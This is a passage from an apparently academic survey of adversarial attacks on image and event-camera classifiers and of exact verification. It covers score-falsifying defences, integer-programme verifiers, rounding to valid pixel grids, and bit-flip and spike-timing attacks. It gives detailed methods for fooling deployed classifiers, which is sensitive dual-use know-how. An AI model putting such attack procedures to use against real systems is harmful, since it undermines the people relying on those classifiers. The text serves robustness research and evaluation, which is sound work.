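A defender can also leave the classifier alone and falsify the numbers it reports. The gradient confusion defence, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the returned probabilities so that an attacker who follows them goes the wrong way. Let $f$ be the true gap between the two highest probabilities and $\tilde f$ the gap after the change. For true probabilities $p$ and reported ones $\tilde p$, the defence tries to solve

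$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \langle \nabla_x f,\, \nabla_x \tilde f \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le \xi$$

In the experiments $\xi$ is 0.5, and the top class always stays the same. For example, a proposal might lower the gap between the true probabilities from 0.50 to 0.40. If the defence changes these gaps to 0.30 and 0.42, the attacker sees an increase and rejects a change that would have helped.

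On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a bound of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% and SignHunter's from 98.97% to 14.53%. Square Attack's successful runs took 11 queries on average, so most of them must have succeeded with the initial stripes or the first few squares, before the false scores could disrupt the search much.

Javeri and colleagues support the design with a theorem about random search. If the true and reported gradients differ by an angle $\theta$, the attacker misjudges a proposal with probability at least $\theta/\pi$, minus a correction that grows with the step length and the number of dimensions. During attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged between 25 and 28 degrees, which gives an error rate of about 15% for tiny steps. That rate seems too low to explain the fall in success. The theorem also assumes smooth losses,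 and the correction makes its bound meaningless for Square Attack's long steps.

The defence itself relies on derivatives. It computes the Jacobian of the scores to decide which way to mislead the attacker, which adds about 15% to the running time. On a network with rounded activations, the defender would therefore need a surrogate and, like the attacker, would have to find a good one.

Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to get around such defences, on an ImageNet vision transformer. One averages ten outputs for each image, and it succeeded on 24.04% of images. Averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same output for the same image. The other attack reverses direction when progress stalls, and it succeeded on 30.12%.

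A more obvious way around the defence is to ignore the scores. The defence never changes the top class, so an attacker who reads only labels faces the same problem as without it. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a bound of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, the defence limited Bandits to a success rate of 35.65% and SignHunter to 20.17%. With the same bound and number of queries, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images on an undefended ResNet-50. It used only labels, which the defence would not have changed.

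## The case for exact search

An attack cannot prove that an image has no adversarial input, however many restarts or queries it uses. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial input within a given bound or proves that there is none. An incomplete verifier checks a simplified, larger set of possible outputs. Its proofs are also valid, but it leaves some images undecided however long it runs.

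Exact search does not use gradients, so plateaus do not stop it, and each quantised unit has only a few possible outputs to check. The obstacle is that the number of combinations of outputs doubles with every binary unit.

### Turning a binarised layer into constraints

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, write the attack as a mixed-integer linear programme. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The change $p_j$ to each pixel can take any value within the bound. Each hidden unit has a variable $h$, which is 1 when the unit outputs +1 and 0 when it outputs -1. If $a$ is the sum that reaches the unit, and $a$ always lies between $L$ and $U$ under the permitted changes, two inequalities tie $h$ to $a$:

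$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1 - h)$$

When $h = 0$, the left inequality gives $a \le 0$, and when $h = 1$, the right one gives $a \ge 0$. The solver then maximises the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the predicted class.

For example, take an image of two pixels with values 0.65 and 0.50, and a bound of 0.1. One hidden unit subtracts the second pixel from the first. The other adds the pixels and subtracts 1, a shift that batch normalisation (a rescaling step common in binarised networks) could introduce. The sums are

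$$a_1 = 0.15 + p_1 - p_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.15 + p_1 + p_2$$

and both can range from -0.05 to 0.35. Suppose that the margin is $4h_1 + 4h_2 - 3$. It is 5 when both units output +1, as they do on the original image, 1 when only one does, and -3 when neither does. The attacker therefore has to switch both units to -1. Each can switch on its own, so looking at the units separately does not show whether the image is safe.

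When $a$ is exactly zero, the published inequalities allow $h$ to be 0 or 1, but the network always outputs +1. A sum of an even number of +1s and -1s is often exactly zero unless batch normalisation shifts it, so the solver may report an adversarial input that doesn't fool the real network. Running the network on that input would expose the error. Proofs that no adversarial input exists remain valid, because the inequalities still allow everything the real network can do.

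### Branch and bound

Two layers of 100 binary units have $2^{200}$ combinations of outputs, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Solvers avoid trying most of them by branch and bound. They first let every $h$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. The lowest margin in this relaxed problem can't be higher than the true lowest margin, so if it is positive, the image is safe. On the two-unit example, the search could run as follows:

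1. The relaxed problem has a lowest margin of -1.86, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ both at 1/7. This is negative, so the solver has to continue.
2. It tries $h_1 = 1$. The margin is now at least 1 whatever $h_2$ is, so the solver prunes this branch without looking at $h_2$.
3. It undoes that choice and tries $h_1 = 0$. The relaxed margin is again -1.86.
4. It adds $h_2 = 0$. Both sums would have to be zero or less, but together they equal $0.3 + 2p_1$, which is at least 0.1. No permitted change achieves this.
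5. It undoes the last choice and tries $h_2 = 1$. The margin is 1, no branches remain, and the solver has proved that the image is safe.

With a bound of 0.2, the fourth step would succeed. Darkening the first pixel by 0.2 brings both sums to -0.05 and the margin to -3.

Auto-PGD also backtracks after a failure, but it relies on a heuristic to judge that the abandoned direction was poor. Branch and bound abandons a branch only after proving that the branch contains no adversarial input, so it never has to search it again.

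The search is fast when the relaxed problem is close to the real one, which depends on the limits $L$ and $U$. If the example used -1 and 1 instead of -0.05 and 0.35, the relaxed margin in the first step would be -2.6, further from the true value of 1. For a convolutional MNIST network, the verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 58 seconds when it calculated the limits for all possible images instead of only those near the original, and 4,598 seconds when it replaced each pair of limits with a symmetric pair.

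### Where the full programme stopped

Khalil and colleagues trained fully connected binarised networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. The networks had between two and five hidden layers of 100 units, or two hidden layers of up to 500. On 100 test images from each set, the attacker had to make the network choose the class that originally had the second-highest score.

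For networks with two layers of 100 units and a bound of 0.01, the solver found the best attack on every image, in 27 seconds on average. With two layers of 200 units, the average was 777 seconds. At larger bounds, most runs reached a limit of 1,800 seconds. The paper also gives a limit of three minutes for all methods, which is inconsistent with an average of 777 seconds. Galloway and colleagues had attacked binarised MNIST networks with a bound of 0.3, 30 times the 0.01 bound.

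Khalil and colleagues blame the weakness of the relaxed problem. In the two-unit example, each real unit is either on or off, but the relaxed problem can leave both one-seventh on and so reach a margin that the network never could. In a network with hundreds of units, the solver may have to fix many of them before the relaxed margin is a useful bound on the real one.

On the small networks, the exact solutions were still better than those found by iterated FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps like PGD. This attack maximised the difference between two scores directly, so a saturated cross-entropy loss can't explain the gap. Khalil and colleagues point instead to the surrogate gradient. When they varied one input value of a small binarised network, its outputs behaved very differently from those of the smooth version used to calculate gradients.

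However, they seem to have used the smooth version for both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues found that using a smooth forward pass can weaken an attack many times over. A gradient attack with an exact forward pass might therefore have closed part of the gap.

### Working backwards one layer at a time

To attack larger networks, Khalil and colleagues split the programme into small ones. Their method, IProp, starts from the last hidden layer and works back to the image:

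1. It works out which output of each unit in the last hidden layer would most help the target class.
2. It takes the units that already have this ideal output and adds a small random group of those that don't. Together, these are its goals.
3. It solves an integer programme to find outputs of the previous layer that meet as many goals as possible. These outputs become the goals for that layer, and it repeats the step until it reaches the first hidden layer.
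4. It looks for pixel changes within the bound that meet as many of the first layer's goals as possible.
5. It runs the real network on the result and keeps the changes if the target class has gained on the predicted class.

If several solutions meet equally many goals, IProp picks the one that changes the fewest units, because the earlier layers are more likely to be able to produce it. The random group starts at 5% of the layer's width. Every five rounds, IProp halves the group if it has found no better solution, much as Auto-PGD shortens its steps.

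Each small programme is still hard in theory, but it covers only one layer, and the solver usually finished it in a few seconds. However, IProp picks a layer's outputs without checking whether any permitted image can produce them. If it fails, there may still be an adversarial input, so IProp is an attack and can't prove robustness.

With three minutes per image, IProp fooled more images than FGSM on nearly all the networks and bounds. On the smallest networks, its success rate was close to that of the full programme. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp usually overtook it a few seconds later. Running FGSM for five seconds and then starting IProp from the result raised IProp's success rate considerably in some settings.

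### One linear region at a time

An ordinary rectifier also has two states, on and off, and the network is linear, $g(z) = Vz + b$, as long as no unit changes state. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, attack one such linear region $Q$ at a time. For the true class $c$ and each rival $k$, they solve

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (V_k - V_c)(x + \delta) + b_k - b_c \ge 0, \quad x + \delta \in Q \cap [0,1]^d$$

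The constraints are linear and the objective is bowl-shaped, so the problem is convex. Any local minimum is therefore the global one, and a standard solver finds it. In the search tree, this amounts to fixing all the on-off choices at once and solving what is left.

Solving the problem in every region would give the exact answer, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. Moving from one region to its neighbour is also impractical, because the best point in a region usually lies where many of its boundaries meet, which leaves too many neighbours to check. Croce and Hein instead draw random points near the best adversarial input so far and solve the problem in the region around each point. To avoid settling too early on one area, they also search near up to ten other adversarial inputs, which may be up to 1.5 times as far from the original. With their settings,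 the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per run.

Croce and Hein compared their attack with the optimum proven by an integer programme on two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. Their attack found the smallest possible change for all 50 test images, in two seconds or less on average. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced changes that were 3% and 7% larger than the optimum on average, and up to 45% larger. The integer programme took more than 1,000 seconds per image, although Croce and Hein warn that their implementation may have been slow.

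The perfect score does not carry over to larger networks. On an adversarially trained network with 1,024 hidden units, the random search did clearly worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack on 79 of 1,000 images. After Croce and Hein restarted the search from its own results six times, it found a smaller change than that attack on 24 of the 79, so the earlier runs had missed the smallest change on at least those 24 images.

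*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* extended the method from networks of about 10,000 units to one with 2.88 million. Its solver runs on a graphics processor and is about a thousand times faster. It also abandons a region as soon as a bound proves it can't improve on the best change so far, which applies the pruning rule of branch and bound to a random search.

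The biggest corrections were for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The table gives its accuracy on 500 images when attacks are instead limited by the Euclidean length of the change to each image.

| Euclidean bound | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Region by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
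| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a bound of 2.0, PGD still overestimated robust accuracy by more than 50 points, even with 10,000 restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found the same weakness in PGD when they tested Square Attack.

Such large errors were not typical. On three smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the region-by-region attack was never more than 1.4 points from the best result, but Carlini and Wagner's attack did about as well. On the networks with 2.88 million units, the region-by-region attack stayed within 3 points of PGD with 1,000 restarts. It was also slower, taking 150 hours on 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 18 for 10,000 PGD restarts at a single bound.

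With rounded activations, the label is either right or wrong throughout a region, so the solver has no decision boundary to move towards. The attack should still work on a network that rounds only its weights.

### What PGD misses on ordinary networks

A complete verifier finds every vulnerable image, so it can be used to count exactly how many of them PGD misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* did this on the whole MNIST test set for four convolutional networks of the same design, each trained to be provably robust at a different bound.

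| Bound | Wrong with no attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in the exact worst case | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for each of the others it either found one or proved that none exists within the bound. A fully connected network trained on PGD examples gave a similar result at a bound of 0.1, where PGD missed about 12% of the vulnerable images.

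These networks have ordinary rectifiers and no rounding, so repairing a zero derivative would not have helped. The paper attributes the misses to the size of the basins of attraction. If the smallest adversarial change is only just inside the bound, the adversarial set and the basins around it probably occupy a small part of the allowed region, so few random starts succeed.

PGD's lower success rate on such images fits this account. The measurements used one random start per image, so restarts would presumably find some of the missed examples. The paper also points out that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the bound. The network would then look robust to PGD when it isn't. Training against PGD at a fixed bound may push a network in that direction anyway, because it removes the examples that PGD finds easily.

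### Verifying the network that actually runs

A proof about a full-precision network may not hold for its quantised version. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) explains that rounding can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust. It also cites earlier work in which adding bits sometimes increased robustness and sometimes reduced it.

Suppose a device stores scores in steps of 0.25. Scores of 1.12 and 1.13 become 1.00 and 1.25, so a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.25. But scores of 1.13 and 1.37 both become 1.25, and the network outputs whichever class comes first in its list. Similar errors occur in every hidden layer and feed into the next. A proof for the original network would hold for the quantised one only if its margin were larger than all these errors combined, so researchers have built verifiers that model the rounding itself.

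An earlier verifier by Henzinger and colleagues represents every number as a string of bits and passes the resulting logical formula to a general-purpose solver. QVIP instead translates the network into linear constraints on whole numbers, with a yes-or-no variable for each level that a rounded unit can output, so a six-bit unit could need 64 variables. To reduce this number, QVIP first computes which levels each unit can reach under the allowed changes to the image. On one six-bit network, this removed 85% of the variables when each pixel could change by up to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, but only 22% when it could change by up to 30.

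The next table compares the two verifiers on a six-bit MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It shows the share of images that each verifier settled within two hours on a single processor thread.

| Largest change to a pixel | Bit strings | QVIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 97% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 80.8% |

The improvement is large, but the networks are tiny. Zhang and colleagues report sizes of 858 to 894 neurons, including the 784 input pixels and ten output scores, which leaves 64 to 100 hidden units. A second hidden layer also makes the task much harder. For a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, QVIP settled only 20% of images with changes of up to 4.

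Coarser rounding did not make verification easier. On networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, and with changes of up to 6, QVIP settled every image at eight bits but only 91% at four bits. Zhang and colleagues also found that their networks became more robust with more bits, so part of the difference may come from the images rather than the encoding. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites work suggesting that binarised networks are harder to verify than full-precision ones.

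### Attacking before proving

Huang and colleagues encode rounding more compactly. If $t$ is the value before rounding and $y$ is a whole number, they require

$$y - t \le 0.5, \qquad t - y \le 0.5 - \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that rules out ties. For $t = 2.3$, $y$ has to lie between 1.8 and 2.8, so it must be 2. The number of levels doesn't matter here, although the limits on the smallest and largest output still need yes-or-no variables. Their verifier, EQV, follows the eight-bit rounding rules of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, whereas earlier verifiers assumed simpler rules.

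EQV also avoids the solver where it can. It runs an attack similar to PGD, with exact rounding on the forward pass and a straight-through gradient on the backward pass. If the attack succeeds, the image needs no further checking. EQV also calculates a range for every unit, which is sometimes enough to prove that the image is safe. Only the remaining images need the full integer programme, which these ranges make smaller.

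The gradient attack and the ranges help in different cases. With a small convolutional network and changes of up to 4, the solver alone left 94 of 100 images undecided after five minutes each, but adding the ranges left none undecided. With one hidden layer of 100 units and changes of up to 16, the solver alone left 57 undecided, and adding the ranges raised this slightly to 60. Adding the attack then reduced it to 15.

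With 30 minutes per image, EQV gave these results on eight-bit MNIST networks with two hidden layers:

| Units per layer | Largest change to a pixel | Proven robust | Adversarial input found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 8 | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| 100 | 12 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| 100 | 16 | 7% | 59% | 34% |
| 512 | 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 512 | 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
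| 512 | 12 | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| 512 | 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

By 2023, complete verification had reached eight-bit networks with about a thousand hidden units, but only for very small changes. For the larger network with changes of up to 8, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 16% to 98%. The usual MNIST bound of 0.3 allows changes of up to 76. Huang and colleagues ran the solver and the range calculation on 20 threads, but gained less than 10%.

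The undecided share for the smaller network peaks at a bound of 12 and then falls. When the bound is small, the ranges are often enough to prove safety, and when it is large, an attack quickly succeeds. The slowest cases seem to be images whose smallest adversarial change is close to the bound. PGD also misses adversarial examples most often on those images, so exact search is slowest where it would help an attacker or defender most.

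### Networks that are easier to verify

A network's size is a poor guide to how long a proof takes. A rectifier whose input can't change sign within the bound needs no yes-or-no variable, and neither does a binary unit that can't switch. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, two MNIST networks each had 4,804 rectifiers. In the one trained for provable robustness, an average of 121 could change state, and a proof took 3.5 seconds. In the one trained on PGD examples, 546 could change state, and the average time was 136 seconds.

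This explains how the same verifier could handle a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units and leave only 0.31% of images undecided. On average, fewer than 2% of the units could change state. But the network misclassified 72.93% of the images before any attack, so proofs about it are of little use to someone who needs an accurate classifier.

Removing unimportant weights has a smaller drawback. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, the verifier could only bound robust accuracy between 69.2% and 85.6%. Setting the smallest 80% of hidden-layer weights and the smallest 25% of output-layer weights to zero narrowed the range to between 81.7% and 85.0%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

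## When the altered input must lie on a grid

An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker who has to submit a file must choose from a grid of permitted images, even if the network is smooth and its gradient is accurate. Recordings from event cameras can be coarser, with every input value either 0 or 1. Many attacks search without restricting values to the grid and round the result at the end, but rounding can make the attack fail.

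### Rounding across the decision boundary

Take an image with only two pixel values, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to them in grey levels, the steps of the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the margin is

$$m = 1 - 1.5\,d_1 + d_2$$

An attack that works in real numbers might choose $d_1 = 0.45$ and $d_2 = -0.40$, which gives a margin of -0.075 and fools the network. When the attacker saves the image, both changes round to zero, so the file is identical to the original and the margin returns to 1. Yet raising the first value by one whole level would have given a margin of -0.5, so an adversarial file did exist.

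Rounding can also make a large change fail if the attack stopped just past the boundary. With a margin of $15 - 1.5\,d_1 + d_2$, changes of $d_1 = 7.4$ and $d_2 = -4.1$ give a margin of $-0.2$. Rounding them to 7 and $-4$ raises the margin to 0.5, and the network is correct again.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences. In 88% of them, the attack produced real-valued arrays that were not valid images. Someone with a copy of the network can feed it these arrays directly, but a deployed classifier normally accepts only files. Bonnet and colleagues remark that a defender could block most of these attacks just by checking whether the input lies on the grid.

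In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 published tools with their default settings, converted the results to whole-number pixel values and tested them again. For 14 of the tools, some attacks that had succeeded now failed. The table shows some of the results, all on ImageNet except the last row, which is on MNIST.

| Tool | How it searches | Success before conversion | Success after |
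|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Repeated gradient-sign steps of whole grey levels | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | Genetic algorithm using outputs | 100% | 91% |
| NES with PGD | Slope estimated from outputs | 100% | 53% |
| Boundary attack | Moves from a misclassified image towards the original | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | Steps to a linear estimate of the boundary | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | Slope estimated from outputs | 94% | 11% |
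| Carlini and Wagner | Smallest change that fools the network | 100% | 10% |
| ZOO | Slope estimated one value at a time | 58% | 6% |
| MIPVerify | Exact search by integer programme | 42% | 0% |

The tools had different targets and settings, so the table doesn't rank them. Several of the worst affected look for the smallest possible change, which leaves the image barely past the boundary. A further test supports the idea that this closeness causes the losses. The basic iterative method lost no successes in its original version, but another library's version adds a binary search that moves the image back towards the boundary. Bu and colleagues found that 90% of the successes disappeared after conversion when that search was switched on.

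Adjusting the settings completely solved the problem for only one of the 14 tools, FGSM. Its default bound of 0.3 equals 76.5 grey levels, and changing it to 76/255 removed the small loss. Three other tools improved, but they needed larger changes to the input or more queries.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every successful attack produces a valid input. If an attack's successes include real-valued images that no file can hold, the measured accuracy may be lower than the true accuracy on image files. The usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 carries less risk because it is a whole number of levels. Square Attack, for example, puts nearly every value exactly at the edge of the allowed range, so with this bound those values stay on the grid. With a bound of 0.05, or 12.75 levels, the same attack produces values off the grid.

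### Why plain rounding fails

Bonnet and colleagues explain the loss by modelling the change to the image as a vector of length $\rho$ that points in a random direction. The image has $n$ values, and $D$ is the length of the change after rounding. If the change is large, rounding acts like independent noise spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}$$

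In this case rounding makes the change slightly longer. Rounding can shorten small changes, because it restores every value that has moved by less than half a level. For an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels, rounding shortens the change when $\rho^2/n$ is below 0.08, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.28 levels per value.

Below that point, rounding soon removes the change. If the typical change is 0.2 levels, a normal approximation leaves about one value in 80 different from the original. At 0.1 levels, rounding will probably restore all 268,203 values. The effect is sharpest for FGSM, which moves every value by the same amount. Rounding erases a step of 0.49 levels but turns a step of 0.51 into a full level everywhere.

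This model explains failures on ordinary networks, which a change of a fraction of a level can fool, but not those on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Bonnet and colleagues show four images on which attacking that network took typical changes of 7 to 12 levels, yet plain rounding undid three of the attacks. The rounding error is only about 0.29 levels per value, so those three attacks had presumably stopped too close to the boundary, as in the second example above.

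### Choosing which way to round

Their remedy is to decide for each value whether to round up or down. This leaves up to $2^n$ possible images, far too many to test. Bonnet and colleagues therefore use the gradient to estimate what each choice does. If $u_j$ is the change to value $j$ before rounding and $e_j$ the whole-number change after it, they solve

$$\min_e \sum_j \left(e_j^2 + \lambda\, g_j e_j\right), \qquad e_j \in \{\lfloor u_j \rfloor, \lceil u_j \rceil\}$$

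Here $g_j$ is the derivative, at the unrounded adversarial image, of the true class's probability minus the probability of the strongest rival. The number $\lambda$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept to fool the network. At $\lambda = 0$, every value rounds towards the original. As $\lambda$ grows, values switch to the more damaging choice one after another, in order of the ratio

$$r_j = \frac{|2\lceil u_j \rceil - 1|}{|g_j|}$$

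The numerator is the extra squared distortion, and the denominator is the predicted benefit. In the two-value example, with the margin as the loss, both values have a numerator of 1, and the gradients have sizes 1.5 and 1. The first value therefore switches first, which is enough to fool the network. The length of the change rises from 0.60 to 1.

The next step is to choose how far down the list to go. Bonnet and colleagues found that the gradient often predicted the loss poorly on ordinary networks, so they use it only to rank the values. A binary search over the ranked list then runs the real network on each candidate image, which takes at most 18 calls on ImageNet. Like the binary searches in earlier attacks, it assumes a single boundary.

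They tested the procedure on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. At a typical change of 0.4 levels, FGSM's success rate on a ResNet-18 was 10 points higher with the procedure than without rounding. The improvement probably comes from the second gradient, which corrects some of FGSM's choices. Stronger attacks did slightly worse with the procedure than without rounding.

The four illustrated images give some idea of how the procedure affects the size of PGD's changes. On the ordinary ResNet-50, plain rounding made all four attacks fail. The procedure kept all four images adversarial, with changes 27% to 65% larger than the plainly rounded ones but still only 0.32 to 0.51 levels per value. On the adversarially trained network, the changes were 2% to 3% smaller than with plain rounding, and all four images were adversarial.

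Bonnet and colleagues also used the procedure inside an iterative attack that raises or lowers its distortion budget after each step. Choosing the rounding at every step worked better than choosing it once at the end, because later steps could compensate for earlier rounding. Both versions beat plain rounding at every step. All their networks computed in ordinary precision, so the tests don't show how well the ranking works when the gradient is itself a surrogate.

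### Searching whole-number changes directly

An attacker can also stay on the grid from the start. Bu and colleagues' derivative-free attack considers only whole-number changes between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ grey levels and uses only the network's class probabilities. It scores each candidate by its distance from success. If any misclassification will do, the score is 0 when the network misclassifies the candidate and 1 minus the second-highest probability otherwise. If the attacker wants a particular class, that class's probability replaces the second-highest.

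The attack begins with a random collection of candidates and repeats these steps:

1. It labels the $k$ candidates with the best scores as good and the rest as bad.
2. It copies a random good candidate and picks a few pixel values in it to change.
3. For each chosen value, it checks whether more bad candidates lie above or below the good one. It then cuts off the side with more bad candidates.
4. It draws a new whole number from the range that remains.
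5. After making a batch of new candidates in this way, it queries the network on them and keeps the best of the old and new ones.

The "learned classifier" that guides the sampling is a set of limits on pixel values that separate one good candidate from many of the bad ones. Suppose the bound is 8, the good candidate changes a pixel by +3, and four bad candidates change it by -6, -2, +1 and +6. Three of the four lie below +3, so the attack picks a new lower limit at random from 1, 2 and 3, and draws the new change between that limit and 8. The attack resets the limits before making the next candidate, so that a mistaken limit does not shrink the search permanently.

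If the bad candidates are spread evenly over the range, most of them lie below a good value of +3 and above a good value of -3. The rule therefore tends to push values towards the nearer edge of the range, even for pixels that have no effect on the score. This side effect may help the attack, since Square Attack also searches there.

Bu and colleagues report that their attack had success rates close to 100% on a small MNIST network and on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, both for causing any error and for reaching a chosen class. It did about as well as three white-box attacks (FGSM, the basic iterative method, and Carlini and Wagner's attack) and clearly better than ZOO, NES with PGD, Bandits, GenAttack and several other black-box attacks. It needed about as many queries as the more query-efficient of these black-box attacks, or fewer. It also fooled the winning defence from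 a 2017 competition on every image tested.

Part of the advantage over other black-box attacks comes from counting only whole-number images. Bandits succeeded on 94% of images before conversion in the separate test of tools, so it may have found adversarial inputs easily. Bu and colleagues deliberately left the other tools' code unchanged, and a version of Bandits that kept to the grid might have come much closer.

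The score can also saturate, as cross-entropy does. If the true class leads by 20, every candidate gets a score of exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker who can read very small probabilities could avoid this by comparing their logarithms.

### Flipping single events

An event camera records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Each pixel reports an event when it becomes brighter or darker, and software groups the events into time slots. In the binary version of this data, an entry is 1 if that pixel reported that kind of event during the slot. With ten slots, two kinds of event and 128 by 128 pixels, a recording has 327,680 entries. The attacker can change an entry only by flipping it, so attacks are usually limited by the number of flips.

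A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but a flip covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The Sparse Dynamic Attack, which Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, therefore checks the gradient's suggestions with finite differences:

1. It computes the gradient of the margin, using a surrogate for the spikes, and keeps the entries where a flip should lower the margin.
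2. It takes the 10 entries with the largest gradients in the first round, 20 in the next, 30 after that, and so on.
3. It tries each of these flips separately on the real network and discards any that raise the margin.
4. It applies the remaining flips together and starts another round if the network is still correct.
5. Once the network errs, it sorts the flips by their measured effects. A binary search then finds how many of the weakest ones it can undo without restoring the correct label.

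Testing every possible flip would take 327,680 evaluations per round. When the gradient is used to shortlist flips, testing them takes at most 360 evaluations over the first eight rounds combined.

The third step also accepts flips that leave the margin unchanged, so the attack can cross plateaus where Square Attack would get stuck because it accepts only strict improvements. Many of these flips may be useless, but they have the smallest measured effects, so the last step removes them first.

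The attack tests each flip alone but applies them as a group, and two flips that each lower the margin may raise it when combined. The attack doesn't check for this or go back to an earlier round. Its last step also relies on effects measured before the other flips were in place, so it can leave some unnecessary flips, though the recording it returns still fools the network.

Lun and colleagues tested the attack on 100 recordings from each of three datasets: N-MNIST (handwritten digits filmed with an event camera), DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) and CIFAR10-DVS. They compared it with SpikeFool, which rounds a sparse real-valued attack to zeros and ones.

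| Dataset | Success with fewer than 200 flips | Success with fewer than 800 flips | Median flips, no limit | Median flips for SpikeFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 63% | 99% | 171 | 356 |
| DVS-Gesture | 21% | 52% | 769.5 | 1,908 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 38% | 82% | 303 | 491 |

On CIFAR10-DVS, 800 flips are only 0.24% of the entries. With no limit on flips, the Sparse Dynamic Attack fooled the network on every recording. SpikeFool succeeded on 69% of the DVS-Gesture recordings, so its median there covers fewer cases.

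Lun and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time on CIFAR10-DVS. Ranking by gradient alone fooled the network on 69% of recordings with fewer than 800 flips, and using the margin as the loss raised this to 72%. Adding finite differences raised it to 75%, undoing flips raised it to 78%, and a surrogate that adapts to each network's membrane potentials raised it to 82%. The test used 100 recordings, so each improvement is three or four recordings. The effect on the median number of flips is clearer. Finite differences lowered it from 450 to 389.5, and undoing flips lowered it to 351.5.

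### Moving spikes in time

*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that moves events to other time slots at the same pixel without adding or removing any, so counting events doesn't reveal it. Small shifts can also resemble the timing errors of real event cameras. Two events of the same kind at one pixel can't share a slot, so choosing the moves is an assignment problem. The attacker can limit how far each event moves, how far all events move in total, or how many events move.

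The attack gives every event a probability for each slot it could move to. It makes the most probable moves first, skipping occupied slots, until it reaches the limit. The network receives only the resulting valid recording. On the backward pass, following the same principle as BPDA, the attack replaces this recording with a blurred one in which each event is spread over the slots according to its probabilities. The blurred version has a gradient, which the attack uses to adjust the probabilities over 20 or 40 steps.

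On binary DVS-Gesture recordings, moving up to 4,000 events, or 2.45% of the total, fooled each of the three networks on at least 98.5% of recordings. With 2,000 moves, success ranged from 67.9% to 90.9%. Yu and colleagues also tested recordings that keep the number of events in each slot, which were harder to attack. For one network, success with 4,000 moves was 67.4% on these recordings, compared with 98.9% on binary ones.

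The attack's success also depends heavily on how finely the software divides time. When Yu and colleagues used 40 time slots instead of ten, the success rate with 4,000 moves on the same network fell from 98.9% to 13.3%. They explain that finer slots leave more active entries in a binary recording, so the attacker has to move more of them for the same effect.

They report that their attack was often stronger than the Sparse Dynamic Attack on DVS-Gesture and N-MNIST for the same number of altered events. However, moving an event switches one entry off and another on, while a flip changes only one entry, so the same limit allows more change to the recording with moves than with flips.

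### Gradient proposals and real evaluations

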